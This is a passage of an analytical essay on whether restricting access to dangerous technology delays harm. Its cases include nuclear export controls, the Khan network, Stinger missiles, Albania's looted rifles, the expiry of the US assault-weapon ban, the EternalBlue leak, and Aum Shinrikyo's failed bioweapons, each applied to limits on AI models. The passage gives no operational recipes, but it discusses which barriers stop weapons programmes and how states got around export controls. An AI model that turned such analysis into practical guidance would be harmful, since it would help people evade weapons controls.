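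The comparison among the 18 countries with programmes is more helpful, since all of them wanted the bomb enough to work on it. The multiplier falls from 8.1 to 4.4, as we'd expect if some of the original association came from intent. Intent may also explain some of the remaining association, because some programmes were far more serious than others. But Kroenig found in other work that a state is more likely to give sensitive help when it shares an enemy with the recipient, and when the supplier is less exposed to pressure from a superpower. Some states are therefore more likely to get help than others that want the bomb equally.

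His case studies give weaker support. He says Egypt sought the bomb for decades and failed because it had no supplier, after the Soviet Union and China had both refused. But his own list of recipients includes Egypt, for French help with reprocessing in 1980. China fits his argument only in part. The Soviet Union gave it key components for both kinds of plant and trained its technicians, then stopped in 1960. The early help surely saved time, but ending it did not keep China from testing a bomb four years later.

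The political scientist Nicholas Miller gives a different reply to Fuhrmann's claim in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He accepts that civilian programmes increase a state's technical capacity, but argues that they also make secret weapons work easier to detect and give the state more to lose from sanctions, because it comes to depend on foreign fuel and technology. On his figures, states with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek the bomb. Civilian trade may therefore make a state more able to build a bomb but less willing to, and cutting off that trade would reverse both effects.

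### What secrecy could and couldn't protect

Export controls cover both knowledge and equipment, and an American experiment tested how well secrecy about weapon designs keeps others from designing a bomb. In 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment. It asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive using only published literature. Three men took part, though not all for the whole time. To test an idea, they described an experiment in writing, and the laboratory's experts calculated the result. By 1967, after roughly three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible.

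Secrecy about design was therefore a weak barrier even in the 1960s. The physicists had some advantages that a real programme would lack, such as getting reliable answers from experts without building or testing anything. They also never had to obtain fissile material, which is where most programmes spend their money and are most likely to be noticed. Allison and Herzog explain that producing fissile material needs large plants or gives off detectable emissions, whereas the final assembly of a weapon can be done in a small laboratory. Inspectors have therefore concentrated on the material, both to stop programmes and to get early warning of them.

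Knowledge still matters in making fissile material. Engineers who have never run an enrichment plant have to learn by trial and error, and most of the skill they need is not published. Between 1981 and 1991, Iraq tried several methods of enriching uranium, failed with most of them and spent billions of dollars without getting a bomb. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, its technicians stayed until the plant was fully working.

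Allison and Herzog worry that AI systems could replace some of this experience by guiding less skilled staff through problems that once required a veteran. They also describe the opposite view of the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who expects states to struggle to absorb AI into nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier technologies. AI advice cannot produce uranium by itself, but if it made the engineering easier, more states could run such a plant. Non-proliferation would then depend more on controlling materials and detecting plants, and on what governments want.

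### How Pakistan got around the controls

Bhutto began Pakistan's weapons programme in 1972, after India defeated Pakistan in a war and helped East Pakistan become Bangladesh. His first plan relied on a reprocessing plant from France, but France pulled out of the deal in 1978 under American pressure.

By then Pakistan had another route. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of a European uranium enrichment company, returned home in 1975 with stolen designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He also knew which firms made the parts. Pakistan bought many of them from companies in Europe and elsewhere. When governments tightened their lists of controlled goods, Pakistan's agents found other sellers or bought less finished items, and its workshops made more of the parts themselves.

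Pakistan did not rely only on smuggling. According to Kroenig, China gave it highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design from 1981 to 1986. China was a nuclear-armed patron that took no part in export controls, which weakens the common argument that Pakistan proves a determined state can defeat them. The United States also applied pressure inconsistently. It cut off aid over the enrichment programme in 1979, but restored the aid because it needed Pakistan's cooperation after the Soviet Union invaded neighbouring Afghanistan.

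By the dating that Kroenig follows, Pakistan assembled its first weapon in 1990, 18 years after Bhutto's decision and 16 years after the first French help. Israel, with one willing supplier, took about eight years from the start of French assistance in 1959. The gap of about eight years is a rough estimate of how long the obstacles delayed Pakistan. It is probably too high, because Pakistan was poorer than Israel and had less industry, so it would have been slower anyway. Some accounts also date Pakistan's ability to assemble a weapon to the mid-1980s, which would reduce the gap to a few years.

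Khan then became a supplier himself. Between 1987 and 2002 he and Pakistan passed technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of middlemen and workshops in several countries. Libya received a weapon design as well as enrichment equipment, made little progress with either, and gave up its programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, but it probably used plutonium from its own reactor, so Khan's help with enrichment may not have been decisive. Kroenig cites a 2007 American intelligence estimate that Iran might be able to produce a weapon as early as 2009. Iran was still not a nuclear-armed state in 2025, after years of sanctions, sabotage and negotiation, and finally Israeli and American air strikes.

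### Delay and deterrence

The physicist R. Scott Kemp thinks that supply controls have largely outlived their usefulness. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he reviewed how twenty countries developed centrifuges and argued that many states, including developing ones, could now build them without much foreign help. If he is right, controls on specialised parts cannot stop a state that is willing to make simpler machines at home, and the main reason so few states have the bomb must be political.

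In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch argues that export controls have important secondary effects on the nuclear programmes they fail to stop. A government that can't buy what it needs loses time because it has to smuggle it, make it or change its technical plan, and Pakistan did all three.

Kemp and Koch disagree less than they appear to, because Kemp is mainly concerned with whether a state could eventually succeed, and Koch with how long it takes and how difficult it is. A competent team may be able to build a centrifuge but take years longer without good parts or experienced advice. It also matters who the successful teams were, because an engineer in a country with strong industry and no foreign pressure has an easier task than one in Iraq. Kemp's history may therefore understate how hard the job is for the states that other governments most want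 to stop. But as industry advances, the necessary parts become easier to make with ordinary manufacturing, so the delay that controls can impose should shrink.

Controls can also expose a programme. A government that seeks listed goods has to approach foreign companies, and intelligence agencies search trade and shipping records for such purchases. Detection brings the threat of sanctions, which may affect governments more than the record of actual sanctions suggests. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that American sanctions have deterred many states from starting a programme but have rarely stopped one already under way, because the states with most to lose stay out and only those that care little about sanctions go ahead.

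In a hypothetical example, 20 governments consider building the bomb. The threat of sanctions deters 15 of them. The other five start anyway, and sanctions persuade one of them to stop. An analyst who counts only the cases where sanctions were imposed would report a 20% success rate, even though the policy kept 16 of the 20 governments from building the bomb.

It is hard to tell whether a government without a weapons programme was deterred or never wanted one. Miller approached this by comparing the states that began programmes before and after the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. Using data for 1950 to 2000, he found that the states that began programmes after that change were isolated regimes that depended little on the United States. South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on it for trade and defence, gave up their programmes under American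 pressure. Other things changed in the same years, including the number of countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so sanctions may not be the only cause. But a lack of interest would not explain why the dependent states in particular did not start programmes.

The threat of sanctions mainly makes governments less willing to build a bomb, while export controls mainly limit their opportunity to do so. But outside pressure can also make a government more willing. Israel bombed Iraq's main reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack increased Iraq's determination to build a bomb and drove the work into secrecy.

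### What governments did with the time

A delay stops a weapon for good only if something ends the programme before it succeeds. If q is the chance in any year that a government abandons its programme, and controls lengthen the work by L years, the chance that it gives up during the extra time is

1 − (1 − q)ᴸ

If a programme has a 4% chance of ending each year (q), there is a 34% chance that it ends during a ten-year delay. If q is 1%, the chance is only 10%. The controls determine the length of the delay (L), while q depends on politics.

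Diplomacy or war ended several nuclear programmes before they produced a bomb. Argentina and Brazil, which had not fought each other since 1828, both began work in the 1970s that could have led to weapons, and in 1990 they jointly announced that they would stop. Libya traded its programme for a diplomatic settlement, while war and inspections ended Iraq's. In Pakistan, every government after Bhutto's continued the work, so the country built a bomb despite the delay. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons after it had built them. President F. W. de Klerk attributed the decision to a ceasefire in Angola, Namibia's independence and the end of the Cold War, none of which concerned access to technology.

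Other governments can raise q if they use the time. American protection gave allies less need for the bomb, and Kroenig's estimate for defence pacts is consistent with a large effect. Sagan warned that such protection and the treaty can work against each other, because protection rests on a readiness to use nuclear weapons, while the treaty depends on a norm against having or using them.

Under nuclear controls, politics had years or decades to change, partly because every new state had to build its own plants. Unlike enriched uranium, an AI model can be copied at almost no cost once someone has the weights. If a restriction on a model lasts six months, then even if q, the yearly chance that a determined government or group gives up, is 4%, there is only a 2% chance that it gives up in that time. A delay that short will rarely last until they give up, so most of its value has to come from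 what defenders do before it ends.

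## What happened when weapons spread suddenly?

Access to some weapons has changed abruptly for reasons that had little to do with their users, whereas foreign help with nuclear weapons often went to governments already looking for it. Researchers call such an abrupt change a natural experiment. The replacement of Britain's coal gas was one, though it removed a method of suicide instead of spreading one.

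A natural experiment still needs a comparison. The usual method, called difference in differences, is

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

Here A is an outcome, such as the number of killings, in places where access changed, and B is the same outcome in places where it did not. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the change. If killings rise from 100 to 150 in the first places and from 100 to 110 in the second, the estimated effect is 40 additional killings. This assumes that killings would have risen equally in both if access had not changed. The full calculation is possible for the end of an American gun ban in 2004. The comparisons are rougher for the spread of missiles in Afghanistan, army rifles in the Balkans and a stolen hacking tool.

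### Stinger missiles in Afghanistan, 1986

In September 1986, Afghan rebels began firing American Stinger missiles at Soviet aircraft. A Stinger homes in on engine heat, and one person can carry it and fire it from the shoulder. The Soviet Union had invaded at the end of 1979 and relied heavily on air power. Before the Stingers arrived, the rebels had few weapons that could reliably hit a helicopter. The CIA eventually supplied about 1,000 of the missiles. The last Soviet troops left in February 1989. The war killed about 14,500 Soviet troops and at least a million civilians.

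According to The Diplomat's *Afghanistan and The Stinger Myth* (2015), many former American Cold War hawks believe that the Stinger missile forced the Soviets out of Afghanistan. *Guerillas, MANPADs, and How to Shift a Conflict* (Giller, 2026) calls the missile's effect game-changing. A good argument for this view is that helicopters gave the Soviet army much of its advantage in the mountains, and pilots who feared the missile flew higher, where they could see less and hit fewer targets.

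The political scientist Alan Kuperman disagreed in *The Stinger Missile and U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* (1999). He relied on the order of events rather than a comparison. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and was already looking for a way out of the war that year. In November 1986 the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, agreed to aim for withdrawal within about two years. The rebels had been using Stingers for about seven weeks by then, and Kuperman argued that the missiles played no part in the decision. He also argued that Soviet forces soon made the missiles less effective by using decoy flares, modifying their aircraft and flying more at night. In his view, the Soviets withdrew because Gorbachev wanted to reform his country and improve relations with the West, and the war was hindering both.

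The timing is good evidence that Stingers did not cause the Politburo's decision in November 1986 to aim for withdrawal. It is weaker evidence about what came later, since Moscow didn't announce a date for leaving until February 1988. Soviet leaders might have changed their minds if they had thought they were winning, and the missiles may have helped to prevent that. Stingers surely changed how Soviet pilots flew and probably saved some rebels' lives, but they probably had much less effect on whether the Soviet army withdrew.

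The missiles also spread further than the CIA intended. Slate reports that Afghan fighters passed some to rebel groups in places like Tajikistan, Chechnya and Algeria. Fifteen years after the first deliveries, American intelligence estimated that the Taliban still had about 100, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in '80s*. No Stinger is known to have brought down an American aircraft in the invasion of late 2001. Refusing to arm the rebels would not have kept the technology from the Soviet Union because, by Slate's account, Soviet agents stole design data and parts from the Greek army and built a near copy.

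### Albania's looted armouries, 1997

Early in 1997, fraudulent investment schemes collapsed in Albania, and many families lost their savings. The government lost control of much of the country, and in March crowds emptied the army's weapons depots. *Kosovo and the Gun* (Khakee and Florquin, 2003) gives two totals for the weapons lost. The Albanian police reported 549,775, and early United Nations reports gave 643,220, including 226,000 AK-47 assault rifles.

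Kosovo, across the border, was a province of Serbia where most people were ethnic Albanians and had lived under increasing repression for a decade. The Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), which was fighting for independence, was then a small group. By 1998 it had about 15,000 members, according to NATO's estimate, and by June 1999 perhaps 20,000. Albania's financial collapse had nothing to do with Kosovo's politics, so the looting comes fairly close to a change in the supply of weapons alone.

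Khakee and Florquin's research team interviewed 15 former KLA members about where their weapons came from. Most thought the group had acquired few before 1997. Nine named Albania as the most important channel after that. One described crossing the mountains in groups of five to 300 and walking home with rifles on their backs and on horses and donkeys. The interviewees thought that only about 2% of the KLA's weapons were captured in battle. These are the memories of a small group, but they fit the timing of the insurgency, which grew quickly after March 1997. Khakee and Florquin consider this timing almost certainly no coincidence.

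It is much less clear how many guns reached the fighters. People often cite 150,000 for Kosovo and neighbouring Macedonia together, a figure Khakee and Florquin call an educated guess. They estimate the KLA's arsenal in 1999 at 32,000 to 40,000 weapons, by multiplying 20,000 fighters by 1.6 to 2 weapons each. Agim Ceku, the KLA's military commander, said perhaps half his soldiers had no weapon of their own, and the group was always short of guns but never of fighters. He was explaining why the KLA had handed in so few weapons after the war, so he had a motive to understate its arsenal. If he was even partly right, a shortage of weapons was the main limit on the KLA, and the looting eased it.

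The main rival explanation is political. Many Kosovo Albanians had supported peaceful resistance, but lost faith in it after the 1995 peace agreement for Bosnia did nothing for them. In March 1998, Serbian forces killed dozens of people in the village of Prekaz, including much of one KLA leader's family, and large numbers of volunteers joined the KLA. Both events would have made the insurgency grow whatever had happened in Albania. Foreign observers have also blamed a Kosovo Albanian "gun culture". The Small Arms Survey (2005), a research institute in Geneva, treats that explanation as simplistic, and a centuries-old tradition also can't explain why a war began in 1998.

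Macedonia offers a partial comparison. It borders both Albania and Kosovo and has a large ethnic Albanian minority. According to *Armed to the Teeth*, from the Institute for War & Peace Reporting, the spread of weapons there also accelerated suddenly after the looting. But an ethnic Albanian insurgency did not break out there until 2001, and Khakee and Florquin put its strength at only 1,500 to 2,000 active members. Ethnic Albanian parties had sat in Macedonian governments for most of the 1990s, so fewer people saw a reason to fight. Albania itself kept a large share of the looted guns and suffered months of disorder and much crime, but no lasting insurgency.

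Cheap rifles let an existing movement in Kosovo arm thousands of recruits within about two years. They did not create the movement's cause, and the same rifles were available next door for four years before war broke out there. Without the looting, there would probably still have been an insurgency in Kosovo, but a later or smaller one. A smaller insurgency might have made a great difference, because the fighting between the KLA and Serbian forces brought NATO into the war in 1999.

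### The end of the American assault-weapon ban, 2004

In September 1994, the United States banned the sale of many military-style semi-automatic rifles. The law was due to expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it, and it expired in September 2004. The choice of that date had nothing to do with violence in Mexico. But criminals in Mexico get most of their guns from the United States, because Mexico has strict gun laws and, at the time, had only one legal gun shop, run by the defence ministry.

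*Cross-Border Spillover* (Dube, Dube and García-Ponce, 2013) compares Mexican municipalities near California with those near Texas, Arizona and New Mexico. California had passed its own ban in 1989 and kept it. The other three states had no such laws, so assault rifles became legal to sell there when the federal ban ended. The municipalities near California therefore show roughly what would have happened near the other three states if the federal ban had continued. Both groups have the same national government, lie on smuggling routes and had cartel violence. A simple comparison gives about 160 extra killings a year near Texas, Arizona and New Mexico.

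The simple comparison has a weakness, which is that only three of the 38 municipalities on the border lie opposite California. Dube and colleagues therefore used distance as well, for 106 municipalities within 100 miles of a crossing, from 2002 to 2006. Slightly simplified, their model is

ln E(yⱼₜ) = αⱼ + βₜ + θ(Nⱼ × postₜ) + γ(Bⱼ × postₜ) + controls + ln(populationⱼₜ)

The left side is the logarithm of the expected number of homicides in municipality j in year t. αⱼ removes lasting differences between municipalities, and βₜ removes changes that affected all of them in a given year. Nⱼ is how close the municipality is to a crossing into Texas, Arizona or New Mexico, Bⱼ is how close it is to any American crossing, and postₜ is 1 after 2004 and 0 before. The equation includes Bⱼ because violence may have been rising along the whole border. θ is the effect of the law, measured as the extra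 rise in homicides near the three states that lost their ban.

The estimate of θ is 4.688, with distance in thousands of miles, so the rise in homicides was about 60% greater in a municipality at one of these crossings than in one 100 miles away (exp(0.4688) ≈ 1.6). The 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 128%, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The central estimate is equivalent to 238 extra deaths a year, or 21% of all homicides in the area. That figure is calculated as if municipalities 100 miles from the border were unaffected, so it would be too low if many of the rifles travelled further south.

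Several details point to guns as the cause. Of the 238 extra deaths, 235 were gun homicides. The Mexican army seized more rifles near the three states but not significantly more handguns, and there was no similar rise in non-gun homicides, accidents or suicides. In the quarterly data, the jump came within three months of the law's end. *Homicides in Mexico and the expiration of the U.S. federal assault weapons ban* (Chicoine, 2017) reached a similar result by a different method, comparing places with close mayoral elections, before and after the ban ended. Gun homicides rose, more so near the border, and other homicides did not.

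The most serious rival explanation is that cartels happened to start fighting near Texas at the same time. The Sinaloa cartel was trying to take the crossing at Nuevo Laredo, opposite Texas, from the Gulf cartel, and 2005 was a very bloody year there. Dube and colleagues controlled for drug seizures, the destruction of drug crops, incomes and migration, and the estimate did not shrink. They also dropped the municipalities nearest each of the three states in turn, and the result held. One city's turf war is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but none of the control variables measures how much two cartels want the same crossing.

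The increase was also very uneven. Rifles did the most damage where criminals already had a reason to fight one another. For decades, cartels had bribed mayors from the party that dominated Mexican politics, which limited the fighting. These arrangements broke down where other parties began to win local elections. The model implies 118 extra deaths a year if every municipality had had an average level of electoral competition, and 444 if competition had been one standard deviation above average everywhere.

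Ending a fairly weak American restriction in 2004 seems to have raised killings across the border by about a quarter, even though cartels are rich and persistent and could already have bought assault rifles elsewhere. In the choice model above, they are committed actors, so making rifles modestly harder to get should hardly affect them. The likely reason it did is that smuggling is expensive and difficult. A gun sold across the border fetched several times its American price, smugglers drove guns across one to three at a time, and a cartel that used a rival's crossing risked a fight. These obstacles affect how many rifles even a determined buyer can give its men.

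### The EternalBlue leak, 2017

EternalBlue was a hacking tool that America's National Security Agency (NSA) built to break into computers running Microsoft Windows, and reportedly used for years. It allowed a program to spread from one vulnerable machine to another without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. The events of 2017 came in this order:

| Date | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
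| 14 March | Microsoft issues a patch that fixes the flaw | 0 |
| 14 April | A group called the Shadow Brokers publishes EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry spreads around the world | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine | 105 |

Microsoft released a patch before EternalBlue became public, probably because the NSA had learned of the theft and warned the company, as the Washington Post reported. Anyone who had installed the patch by then was safe from the tool, but many organisations had not installed it.

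WannaCry encrypted files and demanded payment to unlock them. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries before a British researcher found a way to stop it spreading. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 hospital and other health trusts, even though the health service's security team had told trusts in March and April to install the patch. The American and British governments blame North Korea, which denies it.

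The security company Symantec found that attackers had used an almost identical version of WannaCry from February 2017, before EternalBlue was leaked, but had to spread it with stolen passwords. That version reached only a handful of organisations, while the later one, which used EternalBlue, reached most of the world in a day. The attackers and their aims seem to have been the same, so most of the difference probably came from the leaked tool.

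NotPetya also used EternalBlue and did far more damage, more than $10 billion by a White House estimate. But the attackers, whom Western governments identify as Russian military intelligence, got in through a hijacked update to Ukrainian accounting software. Once inside a network, the malware also used stolen passwords to reach other machines, including fully patched ones. The same Russian unit had already cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. It had the skill, the motive and another way to spread its malware, so it would probably have carried out a destructive attack in the summer of 2017 even without the leak, though EternalBlue helped NotPetya spread faster and probably more widely.

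The leak gave a means of rapid, automatic spread to people who could not have built one, but the attackers decided how to use it. The group behind WannaCry chose to release it with no control over whom it hit, and collected little more than $100,000 in the first few months. NotPetya's creators disguised it as ransomware but gave victims no workable way to recover their files. By contrast, Symantec later reported that, at least a year before the leak, a Chinese group had used versions of the NSA's tools to spy on a small number of targets.

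WannaCry needed both the leak and unpatched machines, so removing either would have prevented most of the damage. Slow patching is therefore a weak reason to dismiss the leak as a cause. A stronger objection is that a patch itself reveals the flaw, because skilled attackers can compare the software before and after the fix and work out what changed. This old problem became more pressing when AI models began finding software flaws in large numbers in 2026. Someone might have built an equivalent of EternalBlue from Microsoft's patch within months. If so, the leak mainly shortened the time hospitals and companies had to update their machines, and WannaCry suggests that many of them needed far more than two months.

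### Where spread made the most difference

| Case | Existing motive | Ease of use | Best substitute | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stingers | Strong | Some training | Older missiles and heavy machine guns | Pilots adapted fairly soon |
| Albanian rifles | Strong in Kosovo, weaker in Macedonia | Easy | Fewer guns from other sources | Weak control of the border |
| American rifles | Strong where cartels were fighting | Easy | Similar rifles at higher cost | Weak or corrupt policing |
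| EternalBlue in WannaCry | Present | Fairly easy for skilled hackers | Stolen passwords, which spread it less widely | Patch available, often not installed |
| EternalBlue in NotPetya | Strong | Fairly easy for skilled hackers | Stolen passwords, which worked well | Patch available, but only partly effective |

In every row of the table, someone had a motive to use the weapons. This is partly a selection effect, because people write about the spread of a weapon when something terrible follows. The Stingers that sat in warehouses and the looted rifles that Albanian families buried in their gardens have been studied less. Macedonia and the less competitive Mexican municipalities are useful comparisons because weapons arrived there too, but less harm followed.

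Where the motive was strong, the quality of the alternatives explains much of the remaining difference in outcomes. WannaCry and NotPetya used the same leaked tool within seven weeks of each other. The tool made a large difference to WannaCry's attackers, who had a poor alternative, and less difference to NotPetya's, who had a good one. The KLA likewise had few other ways to get large numbers of rifles.

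Defences explain why an effect lasts or fades. Soviet pilots had a strong incentive to adapt to the Stinger because their own lives were at risk, and an air force can order every crew to carry flares, whereas no one could order every company and hospital in the world to update its computers. But with so few cases, and four conditions that often occur together, we can't say how much each condition contributes. Only the Mexican estimate has a proper confidence interval, and that interval is wide.

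### Getting weapons back

All these cases concern the spread of a weapon, and restricting it later may not reverse the effect. Dube and colleagues checked this by repeating their analysis for 1994, when the ban began. If the supply of rifles increased killings near Texas, Arizona and New Mexico, cutting it off should have reduced them, but they found no significant change. They attribute this partly to cartels being at peace with local politicians at the time, and partly to guns lasting for decades, so that stopping sales does little about the guns people already have. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that the ban saved lives. Its confidence interval includes a fall in killings of about a third at the crossings compared with places 100 miles away.

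Albania's experience supports the point about durability. People there gave back the weapons they had least use for. By September 2001, according to Khakee and Florquin, collectors had recovered 46% of the looted machine guns and 19% of the old bolt-action rifles, but only 7.7% of the AK-47s and 0.4% of the pistols. *Ready or Not?* (Hvidemose, Istrefi and colleagues, 2009) puts the total collected by 2005 at 201,365 weapons, against an estimated 524,226 looted. Some of the collected weapons may have been in private hands before 1997, so the true recovery rate is uncertain.

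Reducing the flow of new weapons can still work after many have spread. *Taking stocks* (McDougal and Campbell, 2026) estimates that smugglers take 85,000 to 135,000 guns a year from the United States into Mexico, and that a small group of American dealers sells a large share of them. *Trigger warning*, a companion paper by McDougal and Campbell, followed individual dealers over time. Each additional citation from federal inspectors was associated with a 20% to 44% fall in the number of a dealer's guns that turned up in Mexican seizures and trafficking cases. Some smugglers may have switched to other dealers, which a comparison within dealers would miss, so the fall in the total flow is probably smaller.

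Guns wear out and police seize some every year, but a published hacking tool stays in circulation. EternalBlue remained available to anyone after 2017, and the only way to make it less useful was to fix the machines it could attack.

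## What stops people making biological and chemical weapons, and does AI remove it?

EternalBlue did the same thing for everyone who downloaded it. Instructions for growing a dangerous microbe don't work like that, because the reader still has to get the microbe, keep it alive, make enough of it and reach the victims without falling ill first. The chance that an attempt succeeds is a product:

s = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

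Here each p is the chance of completing one step once the earlier ones are done. Raising a step's chance from 90% to 100% increases s by a ninth, while raising it from 10% to 100% increases s tenfold. The table shows three invented groups and what happens to each if AI guidance raises the chance of making the weapon to 90%.

| What the group lacks | Getting materials | Making the weapon | Using it | Success without AI | Success with AI |
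|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 90% | 10% | 90% | 8.1% | 72.9% |
| Materials | 5% | 90% | 90% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Everything | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Withholding the AI would make a very large difference to the group that lacks only skill, but none to the group that lacks only materials. With the AI, the group that lacks everything is nine times as likely to succeed, but it still fails more than 99 times in 100. Real groups are harder to classify, because they seldom find out exactly why they failed, and outsiders usually learn even less.

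### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a yoga school in Tokyo and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse and later decided that the cult should bring it about. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs the cult's weapons programmes partly from interviews with former leaders, some of them on death row. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek's summary of the findings, calls the biological programme the most extensive uncovered outside a state. The cult had millions of dollars to spend on that programme, and Seiichi Endo, who led it, had done doctoral studies in virology.

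In 1990 cult members drove trucks past two American naval bases, an airport and Japan's parliament, spraying a liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. In 1993 they sprayed what they hoped was anthrax in Tokyo. Nobody seems to have fallen ill either time, including members who accidentally inhaled the spray. One man reportedly fell into a tank of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms of poisoning. The cult had sprayed the liquid even though it hadn't harmed the mice they tested it on.

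Aum most likely failed because it never had a dangerous microbe. It avoided ordering from the collections that supply laboratories, apparently because it feared that the police could trace an order, and its anthrax was a strain used in vaccines. But Bleek thinks the cult would have failed even with a better strain. It would probably have struggled to grow the strain. If it had succeeded, members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it, and their crude sprayers would have reached few other people.

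Some of the cult's trouble came from how it ran itself. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), reporting from the launch of the Danzig study, says leaders exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara. The cult was also easily frightened. When police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, Aum expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. The police had a better chance to discover the weapons work in 1993, when neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them for anthrax until after the cult attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995.

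Aum used sarin, a nerve agent, in that attack and in an earlier one in the city of Matsumoto, killing 20 people in all and making thousands ill. Danzig argues that the cult did better with sarin than with biological weapons because growing bacteria takes hands-on experience, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum could also buy the equipment and ingredients on the open market. Its chemical weapons still fell far short of causing an apocalypse, and it repeatedly failed to assassinate people with other agents. But the death toll is a poor measure of what Aum could have done, because its main sarin plant was idle after an accident the previous summer.

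According to Bleek, Aum pursued chemical weapons alongside biological ones and eventually as a substitute for them. The difficulty of making biological weapons therefore shifted some of its effort to chemical weapons, which did kill people. That difficulty probably still saved lives, since an effective biological attack could have been much worse, but fewer than the number of failed anthrax attacks would suggest.

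A good AI adviser might not have changed the outcome. Endo knew viruses better than bacteria, and a chatbot might have filled that gap or told the cult that its products were harmless. But the cult had already ignored the evidence when its mice stayed healthy, and no chatbot could have supplied the strain the cult was afraid to order.

### Skill that instructions leave out

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, thinks Aum's difficulties were typical. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) compares state programmes, including the American, Soviet and South African ones, with Aum's. She argues that a programme with the relevant information and expertise may still fail to produce a weapon, because the outcome also depends on management, on how the programme divides the work and on whether its scientists can learn from one another. Secrecy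 makes all of this harder, because people who must hide their work can't talk freely about what went wrong.

Her argument rests on tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people can't fully put into words. In a later essay, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes how the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon from the Russian institute that designed it to a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant received detailed written procedures and samples, but took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in the procedures until scientists from the institute came to work with them. Even then, adapting the process to the site took three more years of testing, and the result differed from the original.

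Some of this knowledge is spread across a team, so it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Hiring one veteran or consulting a very good chatbot would replace only part of it. Ouagrham-Gormley also points out that a novice can't tell when an AI system's instructions are wrong, and that even correct instructions need adjusting to the equipment and conditions at hand. She grants that AI may help experts diagnose problems, though they would still have to test the answers in a laboratory.

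Since the 1980s, analysts have predicted that some new technology would let untrained people make biological weapons, and she thinks they keep making the same mistake. She would regulate AI only after studying what working scientists can do with it. In the meantime, she favours export controls and inspections. Export controls force a secret programme to assemble parts from different sources, and those parts may not work together. Koch makes a similar argument about nuclear programmes. Inspections can help even if they catch nobody, because the prospect of a visit has led programmes to stop work, move equipment and destroy stocks.

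The history of chemical weapons partly supports her. Peter Bergen, in a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the American military academy West Point, writes that Islamic State once ruled and taxed more people than live in New York City. It used chlorine bombs dozens of times and made mustard gas between 2015 and 2017, but only at low concentrations. Despite its money, territory and recruits, it did not build an effective chemical arsenal. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government researcher, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He already had the training, the microbe and a secure laboratory, so a chatbot could not have helped him.

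There are good objections to applying her argument to AI. Her main cases are programmes that wanted weapons in bulk, but a disease that spreads from person to person wouldn't have to be produced in such large amounts. An AI system can also respond to a description or photograph of what went wrong, which a written procedure can't do. And a prediction can come true after a run of similar ones has failed, as happened with terrorist drones.

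### Did warnings create the demand?

An al-Qaeda memo suggests that the group's leaders took up biological weapons partly because Americans kept talking about them. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote that the group had noticed biological and chemical weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them", because Americans kept voicing the fear that they were easy to make. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, quotes the memo, which a journalist found on two computers bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of 2001.

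Al-Zawahiri may have had William Cohen in mind. In November 1997 Cohen, then the US defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, could kill half its people. But George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time of the memo, traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to Aum's subway attack of 1995. Bin Laden had called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998, months before al-Zawahiri wrote. The group already wanted weapons of mass destruction, so the warnings more likely affected which weapon it tried than whether it tried one.

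The programme's budget was only $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri thought hiring a specialist would be the quickest and cheapest approach, so he recruited Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist. Rauf searched Europe for a dangerous strain of anthrax and for vaccines, got neither, and complained about his funding. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree and lost his laboratory in Kandahar when the United States and its allies invaded Afghanistan. Sufaat then approached a scientist at an Indonesian institute, who refused to help.

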